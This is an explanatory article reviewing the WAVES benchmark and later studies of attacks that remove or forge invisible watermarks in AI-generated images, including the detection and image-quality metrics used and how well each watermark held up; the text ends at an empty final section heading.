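# The WAVES benchmark and the robustness of invisible image watermarks

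## What did WAVES test, and how?

WAVES (Watermark Analysis via Enhanced Stress-testing) is a benchmark for invisible image watermarks, which are signals hidden in an image's pixels that people don't notice but a matching detector can read. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested three such watermarks, Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp, against 26 attacks. An attack here is any change to a watermarked image that may stop the detector from reading the watermark, including compression by a phone app. No single attack was the most effective against all three watermarks, because each had different weaknesses. StegaStamp was the most robust overall.

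### Why hide a mark at all

To make its images traceable, an AI company could attach a label to each file, which is simpler than watermarking. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, does this by storing an image's provenance (where it came from, including whether an AI system made it) in metadata. However, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, a paper on Google DeepMind's own watermark, that metadata often disappears by accident and that anyone can remove it on purpose. A watermark is in the pixels, so it stays with the image when the metadata is lost.

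In practice, companies use both metadata and watermarks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes pairing C2PA metadata with SynthID, Google's watermark, and adding a public checking tool. According to OpenAI's help page, the watermark may survive a screenshot when the metadata does not, though metadata can hold more information. Google had put SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. A year later, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone site where people can check whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools.

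Another alternative is to leave images unmarked and look for traces of the generator. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Stable Signature* that the best such detector they knew of caught half of generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in a hundred. At those rates, a platform that receives a billion images a day would wrongly flag about ten million of them and miss half the generated ones.

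A watermark can be used for detection or identification, which Fernandez and colleagues phrase as the questions "Is it generated by my model?" and "Who generated this image?" For detection, the company hides the same string of bits in every image its model makes. The detector reads a string from a suspect image and counts how many bits match. An unmarked image should match about half of them by chance, so the company sets a threshold well above half. With a 48-bit string, requiring at least 41 matches keeps the false alarm rate below one in a million.

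For identification, each user gets a different string, and the detector compares the suspect image with all of them. Each comparison is another chance of a false match, so the false alarm rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. The threshold therefore has to rise, to 44 matching bits for a thousand users. Because identification requires more bits to be read correctly than detection does, an edit may leave the watermark detectable but prevent the detector from identifying the user.

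### How the three marks work

Tree-Ring and Stable Signature are in-processing watermarks, which are added while the model generates the image. Both work with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Most of these models do this on a latent, a compressed representation of the image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that turns pixels into a latent and a decoder network that turns a latent back into pixels.

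Tree-Ring puts its mark in the random noise from which the generator makes an image. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) take the Fourier transform of this noise, which rewrites it as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They overwrite a circular patch around the lowest frequencies with a secret key, a set of concentric rings with one constant value along each ring. They draw those values from the same bell curve as the noise, so after the transform back the array still passes for noise, and the generator runs on it as usual. The mark slightly changes the layout of the scene rather than being added to the finished image, so the result looks like any other random output.

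To read the mark, the owner runs generation backwards. The VAE encoder turns the image into a latent, and a procedure called DDIM inversion estimates step by step the noise from which the model would have produced it. The owner does this with an empty prompt, not knowing what the user typed. The last step is to compare the Fourier transform of the estimated noise $x'$ with the key $k^*$ inside the patch $M$:

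$$d = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \left|k^*_i - \mathcal{F}(x')_i\right|$$

A distance $d$ below the threshold counts as a detection. The watermark uses rings because rotating an image also rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves a ring unchanged. Detection depends on the noise estimate, though, and An and colleagues found the inversion inexact even on unattacked images.

Stable Signature leaves the diffusion steps alone and changes the decoder. Fernandez and colleagues first train two networks together, one that hides a string of bits in an image and one that extracts it, with crops, JPEG compression and other edits in between. Then they discard the first network and keep the extractor. Next they choose a 48-bit signature and fine-tune the generator's decoder until the extractor finds that signature in whatever the decoder produces. The training minimises a sum of two penalties,

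$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_m$ punishes wrong bits, $\mathcal{L}_i$ punishes visible differences from the original decoder's picture, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The fine-tuning takes about a minute on one graphics processor, so a company could give every customer a decoder with its own signature. Building the mark into the decoder also solves a practical problem with open models. The public release of Stable Diffusion added its watermark in a separate step after generation, and anyone with the code could switch that step off.

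StegaStamp (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) is older and was designed for printed photographs rather than AI images. It lets people point a phone at a picture and follow a hidden link, as they would with a QR code. An encoder network takes a finished image and a 100-bit message and computes a faint pattern to add to the image. A separate decoder network reads the message back. The two networks are trained together, with a simulation of printing and photographing between them that adds a tilted viewpoint, motion blur, poor focus, shifted colours, camera noise and JPEG compression. The encoder must therefore learn patterns that survive these distortions. In a test with six printers and screens and three cameras, the decoder recovered 98.7% of the bits on average.

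StegaStamp is a post-processing watermark, meaning it is added to finished images, so it can mark the output of any generator or an ordinary photograph. The drawback is that its pattern is sometimes visible. SynthID-Image, which is widely deployed, also uses an encoder to mark finished images and a matching decoder. WAVES did not test SynthID-Image, but StegaStamp is the most similar watermark it did test.

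An and colleagues chose these three watermarks partly to cover three ways of embedding a mark and partly because earlier studies had found them much more robust than the alternatives. They later ran the same attacks on two weaker watermarks, DWT-DCT and MBRS, mainly to show that the benchmark works for others.

### Testing before WAVES

Each of the three watermarks had evidence of robustness, but the results could not be compared directly because the studies used different attacks, sample sizes and metrics. An and colleagues tabulated six earlier studies. The StegaStamp paper reported the share of bits recovered after 5 attacks, all of them ordinary edits, on 1,000 images. The Stable Signature paper reported the same measure for 12 attacks on 5,000 images. Wen and colleagues tested Tree-Ring against 6 edits on 1,000 images per dataset and reported how many marked images they detected at a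 1% false alarm rate. Three 2023 studies on watermark removal also used different metrics. One used bit accuracy, one the area under a curve, and one detection at 1% false alarms. They used between 500 and 2,500 images per dataset, and one of them did not measure image quality.

None of the six varied attack strength while tracking both detection and image quality. Some of the edits were also odd choices. Fernandez and colleagues cropped away 90% of the picture, and Wen and colleagues blurred images very heavily. Such tests make for an impressive demonstration, but we learn little from them about edits that leave a picture worth sharing.

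The table slightly undersells Stable Signature, because Fernandez and colleagues also reported detecting 99% of unedited images at a false alarm rate of one in a billion. They counted the detections but calculated the false alarm rate from the coin-flip model, since one-in-a-billion events are too rare to count in a normal experiment. They did check the model's assumptions, but Gowal and colleagues consider this kind of extrapolation misleading. They instead test on large sets of unmarked images, as WAVES does on a smaller scale.

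Benchmarks for image watermarks date back to about 1999, though *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls WAVES the first comprehensive benchmark of their robustness. The early benchmarks predate AI image generators, which can both produce the images to be marked and remove the marks.

### The images and the attacks

WAVES takes 5,000 reference images, with their prompts, from each of three collections. DiffusionDB contains images that users made with Stable Diffusion. MS-COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, with captions that serve as prompts. The DALL·E 3 set comes from a Discord channel where people shared that model's images. WAVES uses the reference images, which have no watermark, to measure how often a detector raises a false alarm.

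An and colleagues ranked the images in each collection by an automated aesthetics score and kept the top 5,000, on the grounds that protecting poor images matters less. That choice is defensible, but it probably makes the test easier in one respect, because the highest-scoring images may include few of the difficult cases. Gowal and colleagues found that, at internet scale, these are logos, sketches, pixel art and black-and-white pictures, where a watermark is hard to hide or breaks easily.

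The 26 attacks fall into three families:

- Distortion covers ordinary edits such as rotation, cropping, blur and JPEG compression, which shift or wash out the hidden signal along with the rest of the picture.
- Regeneration passes the image through a generative model that rebuilds it almost unchanged, and the rebuilt version need not contain faint details, such as a watermark, that do not affect how the picture looks.
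- Adversarial attacks compute a tiny change to the pixels that greatly alters how a neural network represents or classifies the image, in the hope that it also misleads the real detector.

In every case the attacker does not know which watermarking method the company uses. What else the attacker needs varies:

| Attack | Number | What the attacker must know or have | Trains a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
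| Distortion, single or combined | 12 | Nothing | No |
| Regeneration, one or more passes | 4 | Nothing | No |
| Regeneration guided by the prompt | 1 | The user's prompt | No |
| Regeneration through a related VAE | 1 | The generator's VAE encoder, in one of four versions | No |
| Adversarial, using unrelated or similar encoders | 4 | Nothing | No |
| Adversarial, using the generator's own encoder | 1 | The generator's VAE encoder | No |
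| Adversarial, using a home-made detector | 3 | Marked images; one version also needs unmarked images from the same generator, another needs images from two users | Yes |

Attacks that require the VAE encoder are grey-box, meaning the attacker knows one component of the system. This is plausible, because DALL·E 3 used a publicly available VAE. But An and colleagues call one of the home-made detector attacks unrealistic, because it needs unmarked images from the same generator, which a company that marks all its images would never release.

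WAVES runs most attacks at several strengths. An and colleagues kept the distortions milder than those in most watermark papers so that the pictures would stay usable. Gowal and colleagues complain that WAVES leaves out several types of noise (it includes only Gaussian noise). It also omits mirror-flipping, one of the simplest edits.

### Scoring detection

The main score is the true positive rate (TPR) at a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of marked images the detector still detects after an attack when it wrongly flags at most one unmarked image in a thousand.

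In a collection with 5,000 unmarked images, a false positive rate of one in a thousand allows 5 false alarms, so the threshold is set to flag only the 5 unmarked images that look most like marked ones to the detector. If the same detector then flags 3,500 of 5,000 marked images after an attack, the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.70.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is strict by academic standards, ten times stricter than the 1% in the Tree-Ring paper, but lenient for a platform. A site that checks a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, and one that checks a billion a day would wrongly flag about a million daily. The threshold also rests on only five images, so ordinary sampling error could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.2%.

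An and colleagues rejected bit accuracy, the average share of bits that the detector reads correctly, partly because it hides how the errors are spread across images. For example, under the coin-flip model, a 48-bit mark needs 36 matching bits to count as detected at a 0.1% false alarm rate. Suppose one attack leaves every image with 34 correct bits, while another leaves half the images with 24, the number expected by chance, and the other half with 44. Bit accuracy is 71% in both cases, but the first attack defeats the detector every time and the second only half the time. Bit accuracy also can't be calculated for Tree-Ring, because its key consists of complex numbers instead of bits.

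They also rejected AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a random marked image as more likely to be marked than a random unmarked one. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag a large share of genuine photographs. AUROC can therefore be high even when a detector misses many marked images at a low false alarm rate. In tests by Wen and colleagues, averaged over clean and edited images, the ring version of Tree-Ring had an AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 69% of marked images at a 1% false alarm rate. While building SynthID, Gowal and colleagues also found AUROC too insensitive to be useful, because they cared only about very low false alarm rates.

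Identification is scored more simply, as the share of images that the detector assigns to the right user. To avoid marking images for a million users, An and colleagues gave every image the first user's message and drew the other users' messages at random during scoring. This works because the other messages don't affect the marking or the attack. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the results.

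### Scoring the damage

Removing a watermark is of little use if it ruins the image, so WAVES plots detection against image quality. Each attack produces a curve with one point per attack strength, and the best attacks lower detection while keeping the picture close to the original. An and colleagues rank attacks by how much they have degraded the image when detection falls to 95%, and again when it falls to 70%.

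Damage is harder to measure than detection. WAVES uses eight automated metrics in four groups. Three compare images pixel by pixel, two compare whole collections of images statistically, one estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and two rate the picture's appeal and its visible flaws. These come in incompatible units, so An and colleagues put them on one scale. For each metric they pooled the values from all attacked images, ordered from least to most damaged, set the 10% quantile to 0.1 and the 90% quantile to 0.9. With $v$ as the measured value, turned round where necessary so that higher means worse, the scaled value is

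$$q = 0.1 + 0.8\,\frac{v - v_{10}}{v_{90} - v_{10}}$$

A value halfway between the two quantiles scores 0.5, and very destructive attacks can score above 1. WAVES averages the scaled metrics within each of the four groups, then averages the group results to get the quality degradation score. A lower score is better for the attacker. Averaging by group weights the metrics unequally, so the single perceptual metric makes up a quarter of the score and each pixel metric makes up a twelfth.

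The scale is relative, so a score of 0.5 places an attack in the middle of this collection of attacks, and the same picture would score differently with a different collection. The score does not mark the point at which a viewer would notice something wrong. An and colleagues found that the eight metrics rank attacks in much the same order, at least for Tree-Ring on DiffusionDB images, which makes averaging them less worrying. But metrics that agree can still differ from human judgment. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees changes nearly every pixel, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison registers heavy damage where a viewer sees a crooked but otherwise good photograph. Gowal and colleagues, who used some of the same metrics during development, relied on human raters to decide whether a mark was visible. WAVES had no human raters, so its ranking probably overstates how much rotation harms image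 quality.

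## Which watermarks failed, against what, and why?

Rebuilding an image once with a diffusion model removes Stable Signature almost every time but usually leaves StegaStamp readable. After this attack, the average detection rate in *WAVES* was 0.001 for Stable Signature, 0.612 for Tree-Ring and 0.943 for StegaStamp. The attack reduced image quality by about the same amount in all three cases, so the difference in detection comes from the watermarks.

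The order was different under other attacks. The table shows two attacks from each family. Detection rates are averages over the attack strengths tested, at a 0.1% false alarm rate. Damage is the average quality degradation score, which varies a little between watermarks.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.375 | 0.594 | 0.357 | 0.62–0.65 |
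| Blur | 0.563 | 0.000 | 0.414 | 1.20–1.22 |
| Diffusion regeneration, one pass | 0.612 | 0.001 | 0.943 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Diffusion regeneration, four passes | 0.443 | 0.000 | 0.909 | 0.44–0.48 |
| Adversarial, using the generator's own encoder | 0.448 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Adversarial, using a detector trained on two users' images | 0.492 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.08–0.14 |

### Stable Signature: a mark that depends on the decoder

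Stable Signature's mark comes from a fine-tuned decoder. Regeneration encodes the finished image back into a latent and decodes it with the attacker's decoder, which lacks that fine-tuning, so the new image looks nearly the same but doesn't carry the mark.

Fernandez and colleagues had already found this weakness when they passed marked images through several autoencoders. Most made the signature unreadable only by damaging the picture heavily. The generator's own autoencoder erased the signature and kept the picture in good condition, because it changes the same fine detail that carries the signature. Fernandez and colleagues called it a strong assumption that an attacker would have this autoencoder, since a company doesn't need to release its original generator.

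In WAVES, the attacker may have met that assumption by accident. An and colleagues class diffusion regeneration as an attack that requires no knowledge of the generator, and they ran it with an older version of Stable Diffusion than the one that made the marked images. But both versions appear to use the same public VAE. An attack with an unrelated VAE, designed for compressing images, left 51.6% of Stable Signature's marks detectable while damaging the images about as much. The result of 0.001 may therefore understate Stable Signature's robustness when the generator's VAE is private.

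Blur defeats Stable Signature for another reason. The extractor was trained to read the signature from cropped, resized and JPEG-compressed images, but not from blurred or rotated ones. In a smaller experiment, Fernandez and colleagues compared an extractor trained with simulated edits to one trained without them. After a 90-degree rotation, the first read 99% of the bits correctly and the second read 56%, barely better than chance. Both read cropped images well. WAVES shows the same pattern, with an average detection rate of 0.995 after cropping and 0.000 after blur.

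### Tree-Ring: a mark that depends on the latent

Tree-Ring's detector works back from the image's latent to the noise. An attacker who has the same VAE encoder can therefore look for a faint change to the pixels that moves the latent as far as possible. The picture looks almost the same to a person, but the detector starts from the wrong latent and recovers the wrong noise. This attack cut average detection to 0.448, and to nearly zero at full strength. It had no effect on the other two watermarks, probably because their detectors are separate networks that don't use the generator's VAE.

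Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, explain mathematically why small changes can matter so much. They use Lipschitz constants, which give the largest factor by which a process can magnify the difference between two inputs. In simplified notation, their bound is

$$\|w - \hat{w}\| \le L_{\text{read}}\,(1 + L_T)\,L_{\text{gen}}\,r$$

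Here $w$ is the key, $\hat{w}$ is the pattern that the detector reads after an edit $T$, and $r$ is the error present even without an edit. The three constants are for reading, editing and generating the image. Yeh and colleagues prove that the diffusion steps have constants above 1 in both directions, so these steps can magnify errors.

The detector finds the mark if the distance on the left is no larger than a threshold $R$. A lower false alarm rate requires a smaller $R$, so the detector tolerates less error. If $R$ is no larger than $r$, the detector misses the mark even in unedited images. A designer could avoid the magnification by restricting the generator, but its images would be less varied.

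This worst-case bound guarantees detection when the right-hand side is below $R$, but a larger value doesn't prove that the detector will fail. The theory explains how Tree-Ring could be fragile, and the evidence that it is fragile comes from attacks such as those in WAVES.

The same dependence on the latent undermines the protection the rings should provide against rotation. Yeh and colleagues prove that mapping the image back to the noise doesn't preserve the rings' symmetry. In WAVES, Tree-Ring's average detection rate was 0.375 after rotation and 0.332 after cropping.

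An attacker can also disturb the latent without having the VAE. An and colleagues trained their own detectors to distinguish two groups of images, then altered marked images until the detector misclassified them. One detector learned from marked and unmarked images made by the same generator, and another from the images of two users with different marks. The attacks using these detectors cut Tree-Ring's average detection rate to 0.499 and 0.492, respectively, and damaged the images less than any other successful attack.

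A third version of the attack trained its detector on marked images and ordinary photographs. It failed, with the watermark still detected at a rate of 1.000. The detector had probably learned to distinguish generated images from photographs, which it could do without using the watermark. All three home-made detectors were nearly 100% accurate on their own task, so their accuracy didn't predict whether an attack would work.

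None of these attacks worked on Stable Signature or StegaStamp either. An and colleagues suggest that the home-made detectors relied on different features from the real ones. They used only one network design for these detectors, and note that an attacker who knew the watermarking method could do better. The rates of 0.999 and 1.000 therefore apply to attackers with little knowledge. Fernandez and colleagues found that someone with a copy of Stable Signature's extractor could remove the mark with less damage to the image than regeneration causes.

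### The warning about public VAEs

An and colleagues advise companies not to use publicly available VAEs in generators with watermarks. They say that doing so increases vulnerability, especially with Tree-Ring or Stable Signature. They give DALL·E 3 as an example, citing OpenAI's paper on the model, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues.

An and colleagues attacked images that they had marked themselves using published research methods, and they did not attack any company's deployed system. WAVES used DALL·E 3 images only as unmarked references and as a source of prompts, so the results don't show that a DALL·E 3 watermark was broken. The closest they came to attacking a deployed system was an extra test of DWT-DCT, which they say the commercial version of Stable Diffusion uses. Regeneration and most distortions defeated it.

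A private VAE in the generator would protect Tree-Ring only partly. When the attacker used one of four other encoders, average detection stayed between 0.888 and 0.953 and never fell below 0.70 at any attack strength. The most effective substitute was a VAE trained on the same images as the generator's own. Attacks that use a detector the attacker built don't need a VAE, so keeping the generator's VAE private wouldn't stop them.

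### StegaStamp: robustness from training

An and colleagues attribute StegaStamp's robustness to its training on simulated printing and photographing. An experiment by Tancik and colleagues supports this. They trained four versions of the same networks, varying the simulated distortions, and tested them on printed images photographed with a phone. The version trained on all the distortions decoded 99% of the bits correctly. Accuracy was 89% with only tilt and blur, 51% with only colour changes, noise and JPEG compression, and 49% with no distortions, no better than guessing.

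StegaStamp survives regeneration well even though its training did not include it, probably because resistance to one kind of damage carries over to others. The version trained only on tilt and blur also became more resistant to JPEG compression. A pattern that is still readable after blur and camera noise is probably coarse and strong enough for a diffusion model to preserve much of it.

A stronger pattern is also easier to see. Tancik and colleagues acknowledge that people can sometimes notice StegaStamp's pattern in large smooth areas, such as a clear sky. In *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of 32 watermarks, StegaStamp was the most robust of the post-processing watermarks overall, but it also altered the picture more than any of the others on three measures of similarity to the original. WAVES scores only the damage that attacks cause, so StegaStamp's first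 place there doesn't reflect the damage from the watermark itself.

StegaStamp's training also helps explain its weakness to rotation. The tilts simulated in training moved each corner by at most a tenth of the image's width. In the original system, a separate network found and straightened the picture before the decoder read it. WAVES rotated images by 9 to 45 degrees, far more than the decoder had learned to handle.

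### Finding the right user

Attacks harm user identification more than detection. After one diffusion regeneration, Tree-Ring's detection rate was 0.612, but its rate of correct identification among a million users was 0.258. For StegaStamp, the rates were 0.943 and 0.766. For Stable Signature, both were practically zero.

Tree-Ring loses more accuracy in identifying users because its key holds little information. In WAVES, the key consisted of ten complex numbers, one for each ring. Yeh and colleagues also attribute Tree-Ring's poor identification to this low capacity. After JPEG compression, a mild edit, the detector still found 92.9% of Tree-Ring's marks but named the right user for only 70.0% of images.

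An and colleagues assigned each image to the user whose watermark matched most closely, so every error named the wrong user. A company could avoid most of these false accusations by naming a user only when the match is very close. Fernandez and colleagues did this with Stable Signature and found no false accusations in a test with 100,000 users, but they identified the right user for only 40% of images after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression.

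### Removing a mark is easier than forging one

The 26 attacks in WAVES aim to stop the detector from reading a watermark. Some descriptions call WAVES a broad test of spoofing, which means making the detector find a mark in an image that never had one, but its evidence on spoofing comes from a side experiment with Tree-Ring. An and colleagues altered clean images until a detector they had built classed them as marked. The real detector found no mark in these images, even at the highest attack strength.

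An and colleagues also tried to alter one user's images so that the detector would attribute them to another chosen user. In a system with 100 users, this worked for 0.7% of images at the highest strength. Assigning the images to users at random would have matched the chosen user about 1% of the time, so the result doesn't support their view that it shows a potential direction for future attacks.

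Removing a watermark is much easier than forging one because the detector's threshold accepts only readings close to the key. Nearly all unmarked images give readings outside that range. An attack that scrambles the reading at random will nearly always move it outside the range too, which is enough to remove the watermark. A forger has to bring the reading inside the range.

An and colleagues saw this difference when they compared the recovered noise before and after an attack. The attack had removed the rings but had not replaced them with another user's. It had changed the marked area about twice as much as the rest, so it had roughly located the mark without determining what values to put there.

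The failure of one forgery method against one watermark is weak evidence that forgery is hard in general. Fernandez and colleagues warned that an attacker with Stable Signature's extractor could write another user's signature into an ordinary image, and researchers have since forged watermarks by other methods.

### Are the marks robust to ordinary edits?

All three watermarks withstood changes to brightness and contrast and the erasing of part of the picture, with average detection rates of at least 0.997. But the rate was only 0.357 for StegaStamp under rotation, 0.000 for Stable Signature under blur and 0.332 for Tree-Ring under cropping, so An and colleagues' conclusion that all three are relatively robust to distortions does not hold for every distortion.

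Averaging across edits hides these failures. Every watermark's mean over the eight single distortions is between 0.77 and 0.79, which seems good compared with Stable Signature's results after regeneration. But someone who wants to remove a watermark can pick the edit that works best, so the average doesn't show how well a watermark resists deliberate removal.

A second reason is that An and colleagues left out attack strengths with a damage score of 0.8 or more when they compared the watermarks. This is often fair for blur, because StegaStamp and Tree-Ring stayed above 95% detection until the damage reached about 0.85. Their low averages under blur therefore come from pictures that few people would want to share. Stable Signature failed at every blur strength, including the mildest, so heavy damage doesn't explain its poor result.

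The cut-off is harder to defend for rotation. Abud and colleagues confirmed that metrics which compare an edited image with its original overestimate the damage, whereas rotated images scored nearly the same as before on metrics that don't use the original. Comparisons with the original make up half of the WAVES damage score, so the cut-off may exclude rotated images that a viewer would find usable.

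The averages also depend on which strengths the researchers chose. Judging by the published scores, StegaStamp's detection rate was still above 95% at the mildest rotation, 9 degrees. For all five strengths to average 0.357, the other four must have averaged about 0.2. StegaStamp tolerates slight rotation but not strong rotation, so a test with smaller angles would have given it a much better score.

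The ranking of attacks can be misleading. Against StegaStamp, WAVES ranks a single diffusion regeneration joint first and rotation fifth, although regeneration left 94% of the marks detectable and rotation only 36%. The ranking first compares how much an attack has damaged the image when detection falls to 95%. If it started with the 70% threshold, rotation would come first, and regeneration never reduced detection to that level. An and colleagues acknowledge that different thresholds or quality metrics could change the ranking, and that there are watermarks and attacks they did not test.

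### What could make the marks stronger

Training on more kinds of damage is the remedy with the most direct support. In internal tests, An and colleagues trained Stable Signature's extractor on blurred and rotated images, which made it more robust to both but slightly reduced image quality. They suggest doing the same with regeneration and adversarial attacks, but they did not test that. Fernandez and colleagues found that each added edit makes training harder, so a designer can't include every edit.

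Tree-Ring needs a different solution because it has no trained extractor. An and colleagues propose either recovering the noise more accurately or adding a network that restores the mark before detection. More accurate recovery would reduce the error present before any attack, but it would not stop an attacker from disturbing the latent.

Error correction adds redundant bits so that the detector can reconstruct a message with a few mistakes. This would help most where an attack damages only part of the message, as with identification under mild edits. It can't recover a message once an attack has reduced bit accuracy to chance, and the redundant bits leave less room for the message. With the error correction that Tancik and colleagues add, StegaStamp's 100 bits carry only 56 bits of message.

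An and colleagues also suggest combining watermarks with different weaknesses. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) tested StegaStamp together with Tree-Ring, using an extra network to reduce interference between them. The pair withstood blur better than StegaStamp alone but worse than Tree-Ring alone, apparently because StegaStamp's pattern still disturbed the latent. The pair failed under rotation, as did each watermark separately; both were also weak against rotation in WAVES. Stable Signature might be a better partner for StegaStamp, since it survives cropping and does somewhat better under rotation. However, any second watermark alters the image further, and a second detector adds another chance of a false alarm.

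## Have the findings held up?

Most of the WAVES findings have held up. Later tests confirm that different watermarks are vulnerable to different attacks, that rotation is a common weakness and that regeneration badly damages them. But StegaStamp has proved much weaker against attackers who know how it works, and researchers have since forged Tree-Ring marks, which An and colleagues tried and failed to do.

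### Attackers who know the method

No attacker in WAVES knew which watermarking method the company used, a limit An and colleagues considered realistic. Security researchers usually assume instead that an attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key, and *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* bases its definition of a watermarking system on roughly that assumption. The assumption suits image watermarks because their designers tend to publish the method and often the trained networks too.

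Many of the WAVES researchers later organised Erasing the Invisible (2024), a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Teams received watermarked images and tried to remove the marks without spoiling the pictures. Teams in the black-box track knew nothing about the watermarks, while those in the beige-box track knew the methods but not the parameters. Human judges chose the winners so that no team could win by gaming the quality metrics.

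*A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a NeurIPS 2024 watermark removal challenge that drew 298 teams and 2,722 submissions. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images while keeping visual quality high. The track with known watermarking methods used variants of StegaStamp and Tree-Ring. The winners, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), reported 95.7% removal in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*.

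That track had 300 images, half with each watermark, and the winning entry left 3.7% of them, about 11, detectable. Even if all 11 carried StegaStamp, the winners had removed more than 92% of the StegaStamp marks. In WAVES, at the same false alarm rate, the most effective attack left 36% of StegaStamp's marks detectable on average.

Knowing the watermarking method may have helped teams less than effort did. The three best teams in the black-box track left 4.3%, 6.3% and 8.7% of marks detectable, compared with 3.7%, 5.0% and 12.7% for the top three in the track where teams knew the method. The tracks used different images, so this is only a rough comparison. Teams could check their scores on a leaderboard up to five times a day, while a real attacker could get similar feedback only with access to the company's detector.

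An and colleagues suggested that StegaStamp's robustness might guide the design of future watermarks. Its training on simulated damage protects it from edits and from attacks that aren't aimed at it. But StegaStamp has no secret key apart from its trained networks, and a trained version is public, so anyone can study how it marks images. A future watermark could use the same kind of training, but it would also need something that an attacker can't obtain.

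### A larger benchmark

WARP, the 2026 benchmark by Abud and colleagues, covers 26 post-processing and 6 in-processing watermarks and 34 attacks. The main tests used 1,000 images each from DiffusionDB and MS-COCO. WARP lets the detector wrongly flag at most one unmarked image in 10,000, a limit ten times stricter than in WAVES. For a 48-bit mark such as Stable Signature, this raises the detection threshold from 36 matching bits to 38.

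Abud and colleagues calculated these thresholds from the coin-flip model, the kind of extrapolation that Gowal and colleagues distrust. Abud's team checked the calculation for one watermark, TrustMark, against 100,000 unmarked photographs. The calculated detection rates differed only slightly from the counted ones, although the bits were not perfectly independent.

No watermark survived every attack. StegaStamp was the strongest of the post-processing watermarks. On each of five image collections, its decoder misread roughly a tenth of the bits on average across the attacks, and its results varied less between collections than any other watermark's. Robust-Wide, a newer watermark designed to survive AI editing, did about as well and struck a better balance between robustness and visibility. This gives some support to An and colleagues' untested suggestion that designers should include generative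 attacks in training.

The benchmark also compared the frequency patterns that watermarks leave. StegaStamp's pattern is strongest at middle to high frequencies, which correspond to fairly fine detail, so the watermark is more likely to survive because it is strong than because its pattern is coarse.

The two in-processing watermarks in WAVES, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, reduced image quality much less. Abud and colleagues measured the statistical distance between real photographs and the output of the same generators with and without the watermark. With either watermark, the output was slightly closer to the photographs. However, Stable Signature lowered one automated quality score by about 4% of its range, the largest drop among the six in-processing watermarks tested, perhaps because it changes the decoder.

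Rotation was again a weakness. Turning images by 30 degrees defeated many watermarks that held up well under compression, noise and moderate cropping. Watermarks with a mechanism for realigning the image did better. *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) describes a separate reproduction of Tree-Ring by Hwang and colleagues, in which the AUROC under rotation was 0.463, slightly worse than guessing. The original paper had reported 0.935. Hwang and colleagues traced the gap to the fact that rotating the pixels doesn't simply rotate the latent, which fits the low score in WAVES.

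Regeneration damaged the watermarks most. The worst versions used FLUX, a newer generator than the one in WAVES, and made most post-processing watermarks close to unreadable, so StegaStamp's good result against regeneration in WAVES may not hold against newer generators. Because the generator redraws the image instead of degrading it, the regenerated pictures also scored at or near the top on quality measures that ignore the original, and a viewer who has never seen the original might notice nothing wrong.

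Watermarks survive ordinary edits better in larger images, but size helps much less against regeneration. When image size increased from 299 by 299 pixels to 2040 by 1300, the average share of misread bits fell from 20% to 7% after JPEG compression, but only from 37% to 31% after regeneration. Tests on small images may therefore overstate the danger from compression, but their results on regeneration apply to large images too.

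Abud and colleagues also tested what happens when someone adds a second watermark. Most neural post-processing watermarks have no key, and applying the same method again effectively erased the first message. Watermarks with a key could survive if the second mark used a different key. Adding a post-processing mark had almost no effect on in-processing marks. Stable Signature survived even when the second mark came from the discarded network that its designers had trained alongside its extractor. WARP does not include attacks fully tailored to each watermark, so the gap that the competition exposed remains.

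### Starting noise or decoder?

Abud and colleagues recommend that companies use in-processing watermarks wherever they can, which they say are the only ones that reliably survive regeneration. This seems to conflict with WAVES, where Stable Signature, an in-processing watermark, did worst under that attack.

The conflict comes from treating in-processing watermarks as one group. Five of the six in WARP put the mark in the starting noise, and only Stable Signature puts it in the decoder. Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, the two that Abud and colleagues single out for surviving regeneration, both mark the noise. Regeneration preserves a picture's layout, which marked noise influences, but redraws the fine detail, where a marked decoder leaves its signal. So the mark's location does matter, and the recommendation applies only to noise-based marks.

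Regeneration also removed many Tree-Ring marks in WAVES, so marking the noise is not enough. The way the noise carries the message also matters. Gaussian Shading encrypts a 256-bit message and uses it to decide which part of the bell curve each noise value comes from. It repeats every bit across many values, so a majority vote can recover the bit even when some copies are damaged. Tree-Ring carries no such repeated message. METR, a related method that carries only 10 bits, was also fairly weak in WARP.

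A mark that survives regeneration can still fail against an attack on the noise estimate. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, altered marked images so that a different generator would recover the wrong noise from them. The change also caused the real detector to miss marks. At full strength, the attack left no Gaussian Shading marks and at most 14% of Tree-Ring marks detectable in images from any of four generators. The altered images kept their general content, but edges shifted and many pixels changed.

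### What the proofs cover

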